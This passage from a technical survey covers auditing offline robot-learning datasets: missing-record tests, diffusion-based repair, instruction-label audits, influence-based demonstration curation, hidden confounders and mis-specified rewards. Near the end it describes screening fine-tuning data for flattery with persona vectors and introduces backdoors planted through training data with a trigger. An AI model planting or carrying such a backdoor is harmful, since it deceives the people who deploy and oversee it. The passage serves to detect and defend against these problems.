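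The resulting training collection has 4,046,550 episodes, of which 2,484 (0.06%) are failures. Failures were already rare in the raw data, at 0.8% of sessions. Because one percentage counts episodes and the other counts sessions, comparing them does not show how many failures the filters removed. By contrast, Ye, Fu and colleagues describe a release from ArmnetBench, a set of 12 tabletop tasks, in which learned policies failed in 2,288 of 3,118 attempts.

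Checking steps separately can also leave task attempts incomplete. In the training collection, 62.4% of attempts still have all their steps. The public release uses stricter limits and keeps only successful steps, and 2.6% of its attempts are complete. The gaps may not matter to a user who wants to teach individual movements, but a policy that must learn a long sequence needs the missing steps.

### When the log stores action probabilities

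A program that chooses actions at random can store the probability of each choice. This makes it possible to test whether records are missing without looking at their rewards. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, applied the test to data from the advertising company Criteo. If *q* is the stored probability of the chosen action and π is any other policy, then

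(1/N) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / qᵢ ≈ 1

The ratio is the single-step version of the importance weight from the AI Clinician example. It averages 1 because an action the logging program chooses with probability *q* contributes q × π/q = π to the average, and the probabilities under π sum to 1. This requires the logging program to give every action that π might take a probability above zero.

Suppose a program produced the two-action log by choosing right 10% of the time, and let π always go right. Each record of right has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each record of left has a weight of 0. The full log gives

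(100 × 10 + 900 × 0) / 1,000 = 1

If 30 records of right are lost, the average becomes 700/970 ≈ 0.72. The weights have a standard deviation of 3, so the standard error is 3/√970 ≈ 0.096. The average is therefore nearly three standard errors too low, which would be unlikely by chance.

The average would also change if the program stored the wrong probability. If it chose right 10% of the time but recorded 5%, each weight would be 20 and the average would be 2. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes a related test that compares the number of times an action appears with the number expected from its stored probabilities. It also recommends saving the random seed for each choice, so engineers can repeat the choice and check that the action and probability match.

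If π is the logging policy itself, every weight is 1 and the test can never fail. If π favors actions that the logging policy rarely chose, the test can fail even on a complete log. For example, if a program chose to go right with a probability of 0.001, a complete log of 1,000 records would have a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. The average weight for a policy that always goes right would then be 0, even though no records are missing.

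Lefortier and colleagues had this difficulty with real advertisements. When they tested a policy that chose products uniformly at random, the average weight was 0.982 for banners with one product and 0.931 for banners with two. Each extra product increased the number of possible banners, some of which had extremely small probabilities. With three or more products, the usual confidence intervals were unreliable for policies far from the original one, so the team based their main comparison on single-product banners.

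The average can be 1 even if the rewards are wrong or some outcomes were more likely to be kept than others. If the two-action log lost 45 failures for left and 5 for right, right would still make up exactly 10% of the remaining records, so the test would pass. But the recorded success rates would rise from 50% to about 53% for left and from 60% to about 63% for right.

### What the documentation must record

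Documentation must give the time and place of each episode, the robot used, and the person or program that chose the actions. Takanami and colleagues store the site, robot and task attempt for each step, so a user can trace a recurring fault to one machine or reassemble a divided task. Ye, Fu and colleagues also recommend reporting how much automatic assistance an operator received, because this assistance changes the recorded behaviour.

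The versions of the data, robot software and processing code should be stored with the data files. In the HoloBrain-0 project, each data package includes a model of the robot and its firmware version. Copying a dataset can lose such information. In November 2026, Minari fixed a fault so that copies of a dataset keep the random seeds and starting options of their episodes. The same release rejects attempts to combine datasets with incompatible states or actions.

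For every measurement, the documentation must state the unit, the point being measured and the reference frame. "Hand position in metres" is incomplete if one robot measures from its shoulder and another from a camera. Users also need to know whether an action is a command or a copy of the next measured state, and which values are missing rather than zero. In *SCAP*, 282 hours of the retained data have an unresolved reference frame or measuring point. Recording which hours are affected lets users exclude them from work that depends on exact positions.

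The record of filtering should include each rule, its threshold, the order of the checks, and how many successes and failures each check removed. It should also list any checks that could not be run. Ye, Fu and colleagues keep the flagged frames and publish a version number for their thresholds, so others can apply a different rule without rebuilding the dataset.

A deliberate sampling bias can be reversed if the sampling rate is recorded. Lefortier and colleagues kept only about 10% of the advertisements that nobody clicked, but they published this rate and corrected for it. Keeping a tenth of the failures in the two-action log would leave 45 for left and 4 for right, raising the apparent success rates from 50% and 60% to 91% and 94%. Counting each remaining failure ten times restores the original rates, but a user would need to know the sampling rate to choose that factor.

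## Finding suspect records with statistics and models, and what to do with them

A recorded joint angle can be wrong even when it lies within its physical limits, and a good demonstration of picking up a bottle can be mislabeled with the instruction to place it. Fixed rules about ranges or timing catch neither fault. Researchers look for such faults by fitting a model to the log and flagging the records that fit it badly. This works only if most of the log is sound. It also produces false alarms, because an accurate record of a rare event can fit badly too.

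### How many flagged records are really damaged

Suppose 20 of a log's 1,000 records are damaged. A detector has a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of the damaged records, and it also flags 5% of the accurate ones by mistake. The number of flagged records is

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 19 + 49 = 68

Only 19 of the 68, or 28%, are damaged. This percentage is the detector's precision, and it depends heavily on the damaged share ε:

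precision = sensitivity × ε / (sensitivity × ε + false-alarm rate × (1 − ε))

| Damaged share | Flagged per 1,000 | Damaged among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| 2% | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| 10% | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 30% | 320 | 285 | 89% |

A detector tested on data with 30% damaged records looks much more precise than it would be on a log with 2%. To reach 90% precision on that log, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

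Deletion can be reasonable even when precision is low. Deleting all 68 records would leave one damaged record among 932 and remove only 5% of the accurate records. Deletion becomes dangerous if the false alarms cluster. A model fitted to the two-action log could score every move right as unusual. If all 49 false alarms fell on successful moves right, 11 successes would remain in 51 attempts. The apparent success rate for moving right would then be 22%, and a learner that compares averages would choose left.

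A second detector can raise precision if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have the rates above and a record counts as suspect only when both flag it, they would flag about 18 damaged records and two or three accurate ones, a precision of 88%. But two models fitted to the same log are likely to share some mistakes, so a person watching the video of each flagged episode may be a better second check.

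### Treating damage as noise

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, use diffusion models, best known for generating images, to find and repair damaged values. Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to data in many small steps:

noisy record = √ᾱ × record + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so noise gradually replaces the record. A network takes the noisy version as input and learns to predict the noise in it.

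The trained network can then detect errors in stored records. Given a clean record with no added noise, it should predict almost no noise. If the record contains random errors of size ι, the ideal prediction has a size of about ι√ᾱ/√(1 − ᾱ). Liu and colleagues score each record by summing the squares of its predicted noise values.

The network has to learn from the damaged log, and with ordinary diffusion training it soon learned to treat the damaged records as normal and stopped detecting many of them. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detector only on heavily noised data, from step 30 of 100 onwards. Around the true value, the noisy version of an accurate record has a variance of 1 − ᾱ, and that of a damaged one has a variance of 1 − ᾱ + ι²ᾱ. With ι = 0.5, these variances are 0.10 and 0.33 at ᾱ = 0.9, which are easy to tell apart, but 0.70 and 0.78 at ᾱ = 0.3, so the damage barely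 changes what the network learns. Even heavier noise would also hide the accurate content. Among starting points of 15, 30 and 50, step 30 left the fewest damaged records undetected.

The network takes 11 consecutive steps as input but scores only the middle one. The surrounding steps help because a joint angle that is plausible alone may be impossible given the angles just before and after it. Detection and repair were much worse when the network received one step at a time.

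Liu and colleagues rescale the scores from 0 to 1 and treat every record above 0.20 as damaged. They train a second diffusion model normally on the remaining records. They then use this model to remove the noise from each suspect record, based on the steps around it, and replace the stored values with the result.

The method was tested on 12 logs of simulated walking, kitchen tasks and a robot hand, with random damage to 30% of the records. The table gives average scores.

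| Algorithm | Damaged states | After repair | Damaged states, actions and rewards | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Decision transformer | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

Repair raised every average score, including those of algorithms built to withstand damage, but it was not always a substitute for robust training. When the states were damaged, the ordinary decision transformer scored higher on repaired data than the Robust Decision Transformer did on damaged data. When all three parts were damaged, the ordinary version scored 41.0 after repair, well below the robust version's 51.8 without repair. Repair can also lower performance, as it did on hammering demonstrations with deliberately harmful changes to the states,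 where the Robust Decision Transformer's score fell from 116.6 to 93.4.

In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced 30% of the actions with zeros. Repair raised the score from 3.8 to 31.3 on the halfcheetah log and from 14.0 to 45.5 on the hopper log. The scores with clean data were 38.9 and 81.8, respectively. The zeros were scattered at random, so the test does not cover repeated faults like the one in BridgeData V2.

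The threshold of 0.20 may not carry over to other logs. Liu and colleagues damaged 30% of the records in a log themselves, then found that this threshold worked best by comparing the repaired data with the undamaged originals. A user with a real log has no originals to compare against. If the rescaling is linear, a single extreme score can also let damaged records pass the check. For example, if accurate records score about 1, damaged ones about 5, and the highest score is 8, a damaged record has a rescaled score of about 0.6. If one record scores 100, the same damaged record drops to about 0.05 and passes.

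### Good movements with the wrong instruction

An episode with a wrong instruction has no noise to detect, because every measurement in it is accurate. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, look for such episodes by checking which instruction the movement matches best. Networks turn each episode into several lists of numbers, called embeddings, with one for each camera and one for the robot's joint and action data. Similar episodes should have similar embeddings.

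For each camera or other source, the method collects two kinds of evidence. The neighbour evidence comes from the instructions attached to the 30 most similar episodes, with closer ones counting more. The prototype evidence compares the episode with the average embedding of all episodes that carry each instruction. Neighbour evidence can be misleading when data are sparse, and prototype evidence is coarse, so the method takes a geometric average of the two, which is high only when both support an instruction.

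Suppose the only instructions are "pick" and "place", and an episode labelled "place" shows picking. For the wrist camera, the probability of "pick" is 90% from neighbours and 70% from prototypes. The geometric averages are √(0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79 for "pick" and √(0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.17 for "place". Rescaled to sum to 100%, they become 82% and 18%.

The method then weights each source by how decisive it is:

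reliability = 1 − H / log C

H is the entropy of the source's probabilities and C is the number of possible instructions. Reliability is 0 for a source that gives every instruction the same probability and 1 for a source that is certain. In the example, the wrist camera's reliability is 0.32. If the joint data give "pick" 95%, their reliability is 0.71. If the head camera is blocked and gives each instruction 50%, its reliability is 0 and it has no influence. Finally, the method raises each source's probabilities to the power of its reliability, multiplies them together across sources, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives "pick" 93%. Since the label is "place", the method flags the episode and suggests "pick".

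Holk and colleagues gave 30% of the episodes wrong instructions. On simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the method's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, ranged from 89% to 100%. Whenever it correctly flagged an episode, it also suggested the right instruction. This test favoured the method, because they chose which labels to change using the same video embeddings that the detectors relied on. They also tested it on two sets of real-robot demonstrations, where they changed labels at random. The F1 score was 94% on the first set and 92% on the second, and 95% and 98% of the suggested corrections, respectively, were right.

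The second real-robot set, with a bottle and a mug, also contained episodes in which the head camera missed the scene. Counting both these and the wrong instructions as faults, the method had a precision of 99.9%, which implies roughly one false alarm for every 2,000 sound episodes. If the same rates held with only 2% of episodes faulty, precision would still be about 97%, so the base-rate problem is much less serious here than for the detector with 5% false alarms. The method found 99% of the wrong instructions but only 30% of the episodes with a poor view. Requiring higher reliability from each source raised the share of poor-view episodes found to 78% but lowered precision to 97%.

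The method needs a fixed list of instructions with several episodes of each, so it cannot yet handle free-form descriptions, where many phrases mean the same thing. It also depends on most labels being right. If every operator at one site used the same wrong instruction for the same movement, neighbouring episodes would share the wrong label and the method would miss the error.

### Removing records or repairing them

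Deleting a damaged record removes its accurate parts along with the false ones and leaves a gap in the episode. To measure the effect of these losses, Liu and colleagues removed every damaged record from a log, which they could do because they knew which ones they had altered. Even with this perfect filter, algorithms did not fully regain their performance on clean data, especially when the log was small. Methods that learn from sequences did badly on the incomplete episodes.

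Each state belongs to two transitions, so if 30% of the states are damaged at random, only 0.7² = 49% of the transitions have two accurate states. An 11-step sequence has a 0.7¹¹ ≈ 2% chance of containing no damaged state, so a filter that keeps only intact sequences of that length would discard about 98% of them.

Liu and colleagues also compared repair with filtering for IQL and Robust IQL. Filtering with their detector did not consistently give better results than training on the damaged log. Removing the damaged records that the detector missed still gave worse results than repairing the data. A stricter threshold did not help either, probably because it removed more of the accurate records.

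Holk and colleagues made a similar comparison on a real robot that looked at, moved to, picked up and placed a mug or a piece of paper. They trained one policy on the log with wrong instructions, a second after deleting the flagged episodes, and a third after replacing the flagged instructions with the suggested ones. Each stage had 20 trials.

| Training data | Focus | Move | Pick | Place | All |
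|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions left in | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 73.8% |
| Flagged episodes removed | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 78.8% |
| Flagged episodes relabelled | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% | 90.0% |

Removing episodes helped the robot follow instructions but left fewer examples of placing, the hardest movement. Relabelling kept those examples. The difference in placing is only 13 successes against 8, which could easily be due to chance. The overall difference between relabelling and leaving the errors in, 72 successes against 59 in 80 trials, is stronger evidence.

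Relabelling can help only if the new labels are usually right. In the tests with the bottle and mug, relabelling with the new method raised the success rate from 62.5% to 77.5%. Confident learning, an established way to find label errors from a classifier's predictions, suggested the right label only 67% of the time. A policy trained on its corrections succeeded in 60% of trials, slightly less than with no correction.

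Repairing an instruction is also easier than repairing a measurement, because the right instruction is one of a short list and the episode shows which, while a repaired joint angle is only an estimate. If the flagged record describes a real collision, smoothing it would erase accurate data. Deletion and repair both help little in the two-action log, where each record is a whole episode and no neighbouring steps show whether a failure was real. Where repair is possible, keeping the original value next to the new one lets a later user undo a mistake.

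### When cleaner labels do not raise the success rate

Holk and colleagues also trained policies on the simulated LIBERO data after removing flagged episodes. The table compares the policies' average success rates over three training runs when using their method and when using LEMoN, an earlier detector that looks for label errors among neighbouring examples.

| Test | Unfiltered | Their filter | LEMoN's filter |
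|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% | 45.3% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| LIBERO-Object with changed instructions | 15.0% | 30.9% | 24.5% |

On LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-Object, removing the wrong instructions made no clear difference. Holk and colleagues suggest that the scene often reveals the task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in pooled robot data.

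The last row tests that explanation. The robot sees a familiar scene but receives the instruction for a different object, such as a request for milk in a scene previously paired with a request for soup. Filtering doubled the success rate. The robot grasped the requested object in 41% of trials, up from 28%, and the object it associated with the scene in 14%, down from 40%. A team that measured only ordinary success on LIBERO-Object would have seen no benefit from the audit.

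A poor filter can make a policy worse. On LIBERO-10, deleting the episodes that LEMoN flagged cut the success rate from 51% to 17%, possibly because its false alarms removed too many demonstrations of particular tasks.

### Screening text for an unwanted trait

A related problem in language models is that an example used for further training can be fluent and relevant yet teach an unwanted habit such as flattery. *Persona vectors*, which Chen and co-workers introduced in 2025, offer a way to look for such examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait. It then averages the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, separately for answers that show the trait and answers that do not. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the trait. The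 book describes using this direction to monitor a model and to suppress traits that fine-tuning has introduced.

One can use the same direction to score training data before fine-tuning. Each example's score is how far the activations for the training answer point along the flattery direction, minus the same measurement for the model's own answer to the question. If the training answer measures 3.0 and the model's own answer 0.5, the score of 2.5 suggests that training on this example would push the model towards flattery. The subtraction corrects for questions that invite flattery from any model. Small positive scores may still add up over thousands of examples, so the dataset's average is worth checking as well as its highest scores.

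This check needs a working language model but no fine-tuning on the suspect data. Someone must name the trait in advance, and a vector for flattery may not detect dishonesty. When harmful examples are rare, most of the flagged examples can be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 examples are harmful, a screen with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5,090 examples, of which 95 are harmful. Some traits may also get past text filters undetected.

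### Scores for a whole log

Sometimes a team wants to know whether a log is worth using before it looks for individual faults. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose the Bellman-Wasserstein distance, a single score that compares the logged actions with random ones. It requires no policy. A network first learns Q(s, a), the return that followed each logged action. The method then draws a random action a′ for each logged state and gives each pairing of a logged and a random action a cost:

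c = Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²

Two more networks estimate the lowest average cost of pairing all the logged actions with random ones, a calculation called optimal transport. Asadulaev and colleagues treat a higher result as a sign of a better log. The whole calculation takes about ten minutes on an older graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time it takes to train a policy.

They compared the score with the average performance of seven learning algorithms on each log. These are the results for the simulated hopper.

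| Log | Average of seven algorithms | Bellman-Wasserstein distance | Average logged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 21.7 | 0.84 |
| Medium-replay | 75.9 | 237.6 | 2.38 |
| Medium | 62.2 | 306.4 | 3.10 |
| Medium-expert | 92.8 | 356.8 | 3.36 |
| Expert | 99.8 | 391.4 | 3.61 |

The score is higher for the medium log than for the medium-replay log, although the algorithms learned better policies from the latter. The actions in the medium-replay log are worse on average but more varied, which gives the algorithms more to choose from. A score based on average behaviour can fail to reflect that advantage.

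Asadulaev and colleagues report that their score tracks the algorithms' performance more closely than simpler measures do. For halfcheetah, for example, the algorithms perform similarly on the medium-expert and expert logs, and the score is similar for both, but the average reward is much higher for the expert log. For ranking logs, though, the average reward works equally well, since it puts the five standard logs in the same order as the new score for each of the three robots tested.

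The explanation of the score is also doubtful. In the formula, a larger gap between logged and random actions lowers the cost, though such a gap is supposed to indicate a good log. The gap has little effect in these tasks. An action has at most six dimensions, each between −1 and 1, so if the random actions stay in that range, the squared distance cannot exceed 24, while the scores run into the hundreds. The estimated returns probably determine most of the result, so scores for different robots are not comparable. For example, the expert hopper log scores 391, lower than the much weaker medium halfcheetah log at 469.

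A score that relies on logged rewards can also rise when the rewards are wrong. If 20 successes in the two-action log are recorded as returns of 10, the average return rises from 0.51 to 0.69, and the damaged log looks better than the original.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple filter for logs of mixed quality that has the same weakness. One version calculates the average reward per step in each episode and keeps the episodes that exceed the average over all episodes. The paper reports that this improves several offline algorithms. On the two-action log, however, the filter keeps every success and deletes every failure, which removes the evidence that right is better. If 20 of the successes for left were stored with a reward of 30, the overall average would rise to 1.09. Every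 correctly stored success would then fall below the average, and the filter would keep only the 20 false records.

Averaging reward per step can also favour short failures. A walking robot that earns 3.1 per step for 100 steps and then falls has a higher average than one that earns 3.0 per step for 1,000 steps, although the first robot's return is about a tenth as large.

### Tracing a policy's results back to its demonstrations

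Another approach is to ask which demonstrations actually make the policy better or worse. An influence function estimates how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a policy with parameters θ, the influence of a demonstration on the expected return J is

influence = −∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ)

Here ℓ is the training loss on that demonstration and H describes the curvature of the total loss. A positive influence means that giving the demonstration more weight should raise the return. Computing influence this way avoids retraining the policy once for every demonstration.

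The return depends on how the world responds, so a program cannot calculate its gradient from the log. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, counting each success as 1 and each failure as −1. It estimates how strongly each demonstration encouraged the actions in each trial, multiplies that influence by the trial's outcome and averages the results. If a demonstration has an influence of 2 in a successful trial and 5 in a failed one, its score is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, which makes it a candidate for removal.

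In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the cameras could not detect, so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every trial. After CUPID removed demonstrations that had contributed to those failures, a retrained policy succeeded in 84–88% of trials. In another task, the background colour had become associated with the way the robot pulled a book from a shelf. Curation raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, though with 25 trials per policy these figures are approximate.

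The deleted sliding demonstrations were accurate records of a method that had worked before the bin changed. A low influence score therefore means that a record hurts this policy under the conditions of the trials, not that the record is damaged.

The bin experiment also shows that trials can provide information missing from the log, which could not have shown that the bin's weight would change. DemInf, an existing method that scores demonstrations from the log alone, gives higher scores to movements that are predictable from what the robot observes. It rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality, and the policy trained on its selection continued to slide the bin.

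A ranking of demonstrations does not determine how many to remove. On a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered performance, while on an easier lifting task about 15% of the data was enough. Agia and colleagues leave the number open and say that estimating influence on a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy. But data chosen with small single-task policies improved the large model π0, which suggests a way to select data for big models with less computing.

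In *Quality over Quantity*, a later study by a different group, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) use a small set of good demonstrations in place of trials. They still train a policy first, then check whether learning from each logged action would change the policy in the same direction as learning from one of the good examples. They score each action by its closest match, because a good example of opening a gripper is little help in judging a reaching movement, and then average the scores over each episode.

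From 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put away a can, Lee and colleagues selected data of which 99.4% came from successes, and the resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time. On a real robot that grasped bananas, selection raised the share of data from successes from 59% to 84%. For the can task, they left the reaching movement out of the good examples because successes and failures shared it, so someone had to know where in the episode the failures began.

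They also set the number of episodes kept equal to the known number of successes. Without that number, they keep half. For a log of 1,000 episodes with 20 failures, keeping half would discard at least 480 successes.

PICKER, the method in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses a robot policy already trained on other data and avoids training on the candidate data. It compares the policy's predictions with the actions in a few demonstrations of a new task, then looks for older demonstrations in which the policy makes similar errors in similar situations. If the policy reaches too far left in both, learning from the older demonstration should also correct the error on the new task.

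Jeong and colleagues' main benchmark had ten new tasks with five demonstrations of each. Each method chose one set of 450 older demonstrations for all ten tasks, and a single policy trained on that set and the new demonstrations. The success rate was 35.3% with PICKER's selection, 30.9% with a random selection and 29.8% with the method of Lee and colleagues. The choice of method made little difference on a larger benchmark. These tests concern finding useful demonstrations, not failed or damaged ones, so they do not contradict the results with the can and the bananas. They show that a score that separates successes from failures well may be a poor guide for choosing among successes.

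### Setting a threshold without knowing the error rate

CUPID and the method of Lee and colleagues need a policy already trained on the log being checked, so they are not strictly pre-training checks, but they can guide a second round of training. The other methods can run before the policy learns from the log, though most need some other trained model.

| Method | What it needs first | How its developers set the cut-off |
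|---|---|---|
| Diffusion repair (Liu and colleagues) | Two diffusion models trained on the log | Comparison with undamaged originals |
| Instruction audit (Holk and colleagues) | Video and robot-data encoders | Predicted instruction differs from the stored one |
| Average-reward filter (Chen and colleagues) | Logged rewards | Average over all episodes |
| Bellman-Wasserstein distance (Asadulaev and colleagues) | A value network and two small networks | None, since it scores the whole log |
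| PICKER (Jeong and colleagues) | A policy trained on other data, and demonstrations of the new task | A fixed number to keep |
| Selection by good examples (Lee and colleagues) | A policy trained on the log, and good demonstrations | Known number of successes, or half the log |
| CUPID (Agia and colleagues) | A policy trained on the log, and trial runs | Left open |

Some published comparisons also depend on information a user would lack. Holk and colleagues gave the rival detectors the true error rate of 30% so that each could flag the right number of episodes. Their method does not need the rate, because it flags an episode whenever its prediction disagrees with the label.

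A team can estimate the rate by checking a random sample against evidence outside the stored values, such as the original video. If 4 of 200 records are wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The detector with 95% sensitivity and 5% false alarms would have a precision of about 9% at the lower end of that range and 50% at the upper end. The sample has to be random because checking only flagged records measures the detector's precision but not how many damaged records it missed.

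The team can estimate a detector's sensitivity by inserting known faults into a copy of the log and counting how many it finds. The inserted faults should resemble those the equipment and operators produce. A detector tested only on scattered random errors may find nearly all of them and still miss a calibration error that affects every record from one robot.

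## Faults that inspecting the data cannot reveal

A check compares records with one another or with a rule, so even a thorough check will miss a false record that obeys the rule and resembles the records around it.

Suppose a faulty sensor recorded 20 of the 60 successes for the action "right" in the two-action log as failures. Every reward would still be a valid value. Zhang and colleagues showed in their lower-bound proof that no analysis of the log could tell these errors from real failures.

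Videos of the attempts could settle the question. Someone who watched ten videos chosen at random from the 60 recorded failures of right would have a 99% chance of finding at least one success that was recorded as a failure. If the ten were chosen from the whole log, the chance would be only 18%. Outside evidence takes a lot of work to collect, so it makes sense to collect it where an error would change the policy's choice.

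### Errors that all the records share

Holk and colleagues' instruction audit relies on most labels being right. They tested it on systematic errors by changing labels within clusters of similar episodes. Its F1 score stayed at 90% or above on all four simulated benchmarks, but most labels in these tests were still correct.

The audit compares each episode with 30 similar ones. If operators had labelled 70 of 100 picking episodes "place", about 21 of the 30 in each comparison would have the wrong label. The audit could then flag the 30 correctly labelled picking episodes and suggest changing their labels to "place".

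Some shared errors are harmless. If the sensor missed a third of the successes for both actions, the recorded rates would be 33% for left and 40% for right, and right would still have the higher rate. A joint sensor that always reads 2° too high may also do little damage while the same robot runs the policy, because the policy receives the same false readings it learned from. The offset becomes a problem when a technician corrects the sensor or the team moves the policy to another robot.

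An independent measurement exposes this kind of error. For example, an operator can measure the position of a mark with a ruler, then guide the gripper to it. If the logged gripper position is 2 cm from the mark, either the sensor or the robot model is wrong.

### Events that never entered the log

Li and colleagues note that in fields such as robotics and healthcare, only qualified people or programs collect the data, or a safety mechanism intervenes before a disaster. If an operator stops an arm just before it hits a shelf and the log does not mark the intervention, the episode looks as if it ended safely on its own. An event may also be missing by chance. If a gripper jams once in 10,000 attempts, a log of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no jam.

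Emergency-stop reports, repair bills and the robot's own counter can reveal missing events. If the counter shows 1,040 attempts and the log of the two actions holds only 1,000, someone has to find out what happened in the other 40. If all 40 were failed attempts at right that crashed the recording software, then right actually succeeded in 60 of 140 attempts, or 43%, and left was the better action.

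A team can use a simulator or a padded test area to stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, but this adds to the data only the events that someone thought of.

### Reasons that the log leaves out

In the earlier hospital example, a useful drug looked harmful because nobody had recorded how ill the patients were. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* states that offline data cannot verify the usual assumption that there are no hidden causes.

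Without that assumption, the hospital's log supports few conclusions. Of 200 patients, 100 received the drug, and 58 of them survived. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have survived with it. If everyone had received the drug, survival could therefore have been anywhere from 29%, if all of the others had died, to 79%, if all had lived. Of the 100 who did not receive it, 72 survived, so survival if nobody had received the drug could have been anywhere from 36% to 86%.

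Sensitivity analysis, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes, narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden cause can be. If an analyst assumes that the two groups' survival rates would differ by at most 10 percentage points under the same treatment, the ranges shrink to 53–63% with the drug and 67–77% without it, so the drug still looks harmful. In the example, the groups actually differ by 24 points. The ranges begin to overlap once the assumed limit reaches 14 points, so the conclusion depends on a limit that the analyst has to get from outside the data.

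A randomised trial can supply the missing evidence. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a test for hidden causes that compares average outcomes in a trial with those in ordinary records. A trial with 100 patients in each group should show a benefit of about 10 points, whereas the log shows a harm of 14. This 24-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. It would point to a hidden cause only if the trial enrolled similar patients, since trials and records sometimes disagree for other reasons (*Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies*, 2024).

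As an alternative to trials, *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) lists tests that use negative controls, which are outcomes the treatment should not affect. For instance, if patients who received the drug had more old fractures, the groups differed before treatment. According to the paper, tests for the presence of a hidden cause do not measure its strength, and with enough data they reject even records in which its influence is negligible.

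In robotics, limiting what operators see can often keep them from acting on information the robot lacks. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes an experiment in which a block lay outside the robot's initial view and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators who could see the block, or already knew where it was, reached straight for it. A policy trained on those demonstrations could only guess which hand to use. When the demonstrations included looking for the block first, the recorded images showed the reason for the choice. Showing operators only the robot's view did not help if they remembered where the block was.

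*Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) tested a similar restriction with mobile robots. All the policies did substantially better when the operators had worked from the robot's onboard camera than when they had used views that the policy would lack. The restricted operators may have pushed the boxes less efficiently, but their actions depended on information the policy also received.

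A hidden reason for an operator's actions can also make a check of demonstration quality give the wrong result. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that demonstrations that are consistent from the operator's viewpoint can look inconsistent from the policy's. A filter for erratic behaviour might delete them even though the operator responded correctly every time.

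If the data already exist, earlier observations may help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) shows that a policy with access to the history can infer something about factors that the expert saw but the log omits. For example, an expert who swerved a moment ago may have seen an obstacle. The paper also cites evidence that asking the expert for new labels with DAgger helps, but an expert is not always available.

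### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Suppose the reward in the two-action log is 1 when a camera detects an object in a box. 20 of the 60 objects the robot delivered by going right arrived broken, and none of those it delivered by going left did. The robot delivered an unbroken object in 40% of attempts going right and 50% going left. Recalculating the rewards from the camera images would reveal no errors, but the learner would still choose right, the worse action.

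Testing the trained policy with the same camera would repeat the mistake. Someone has to open the box or estimate the cost of breakages from customer complaints. Even good results on such a test would not prove that the reward was right, because Li and colleagues trained good policies with rewards that were plainly wrong.

### Conditions that changed after collection

An accurate log can go out of date when conditions change. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze, where the wind disturbs the robot's compass. Policies that rely on the compass learn to treat the wind's effect as part of the robot's heading, and they turn into walls when the wind changes direction. Policies that ignore the compass and use position, joint angles and speed learn to get through the maze. Choosing which sensor to ignore requires knowing what the wind affects.

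Similarly, in the experiments of Agia and colleagues, the demonstrations of sliding the recycling bin were accurate until someone shifted the weight inside. A user can tell from a record of the date, the software version and any repairs that conditions may have changed, but only new attempts show whether the change matters. If the success rate for right had fallen from 60% to 40%, 100 new attempts would produce about 40 successes, almost three standard errors below the logged rate.

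### Tampering that looks ordinary

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a model through its training data. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern in an image. Many defences treat the planted examples as outliers and try to remove them.

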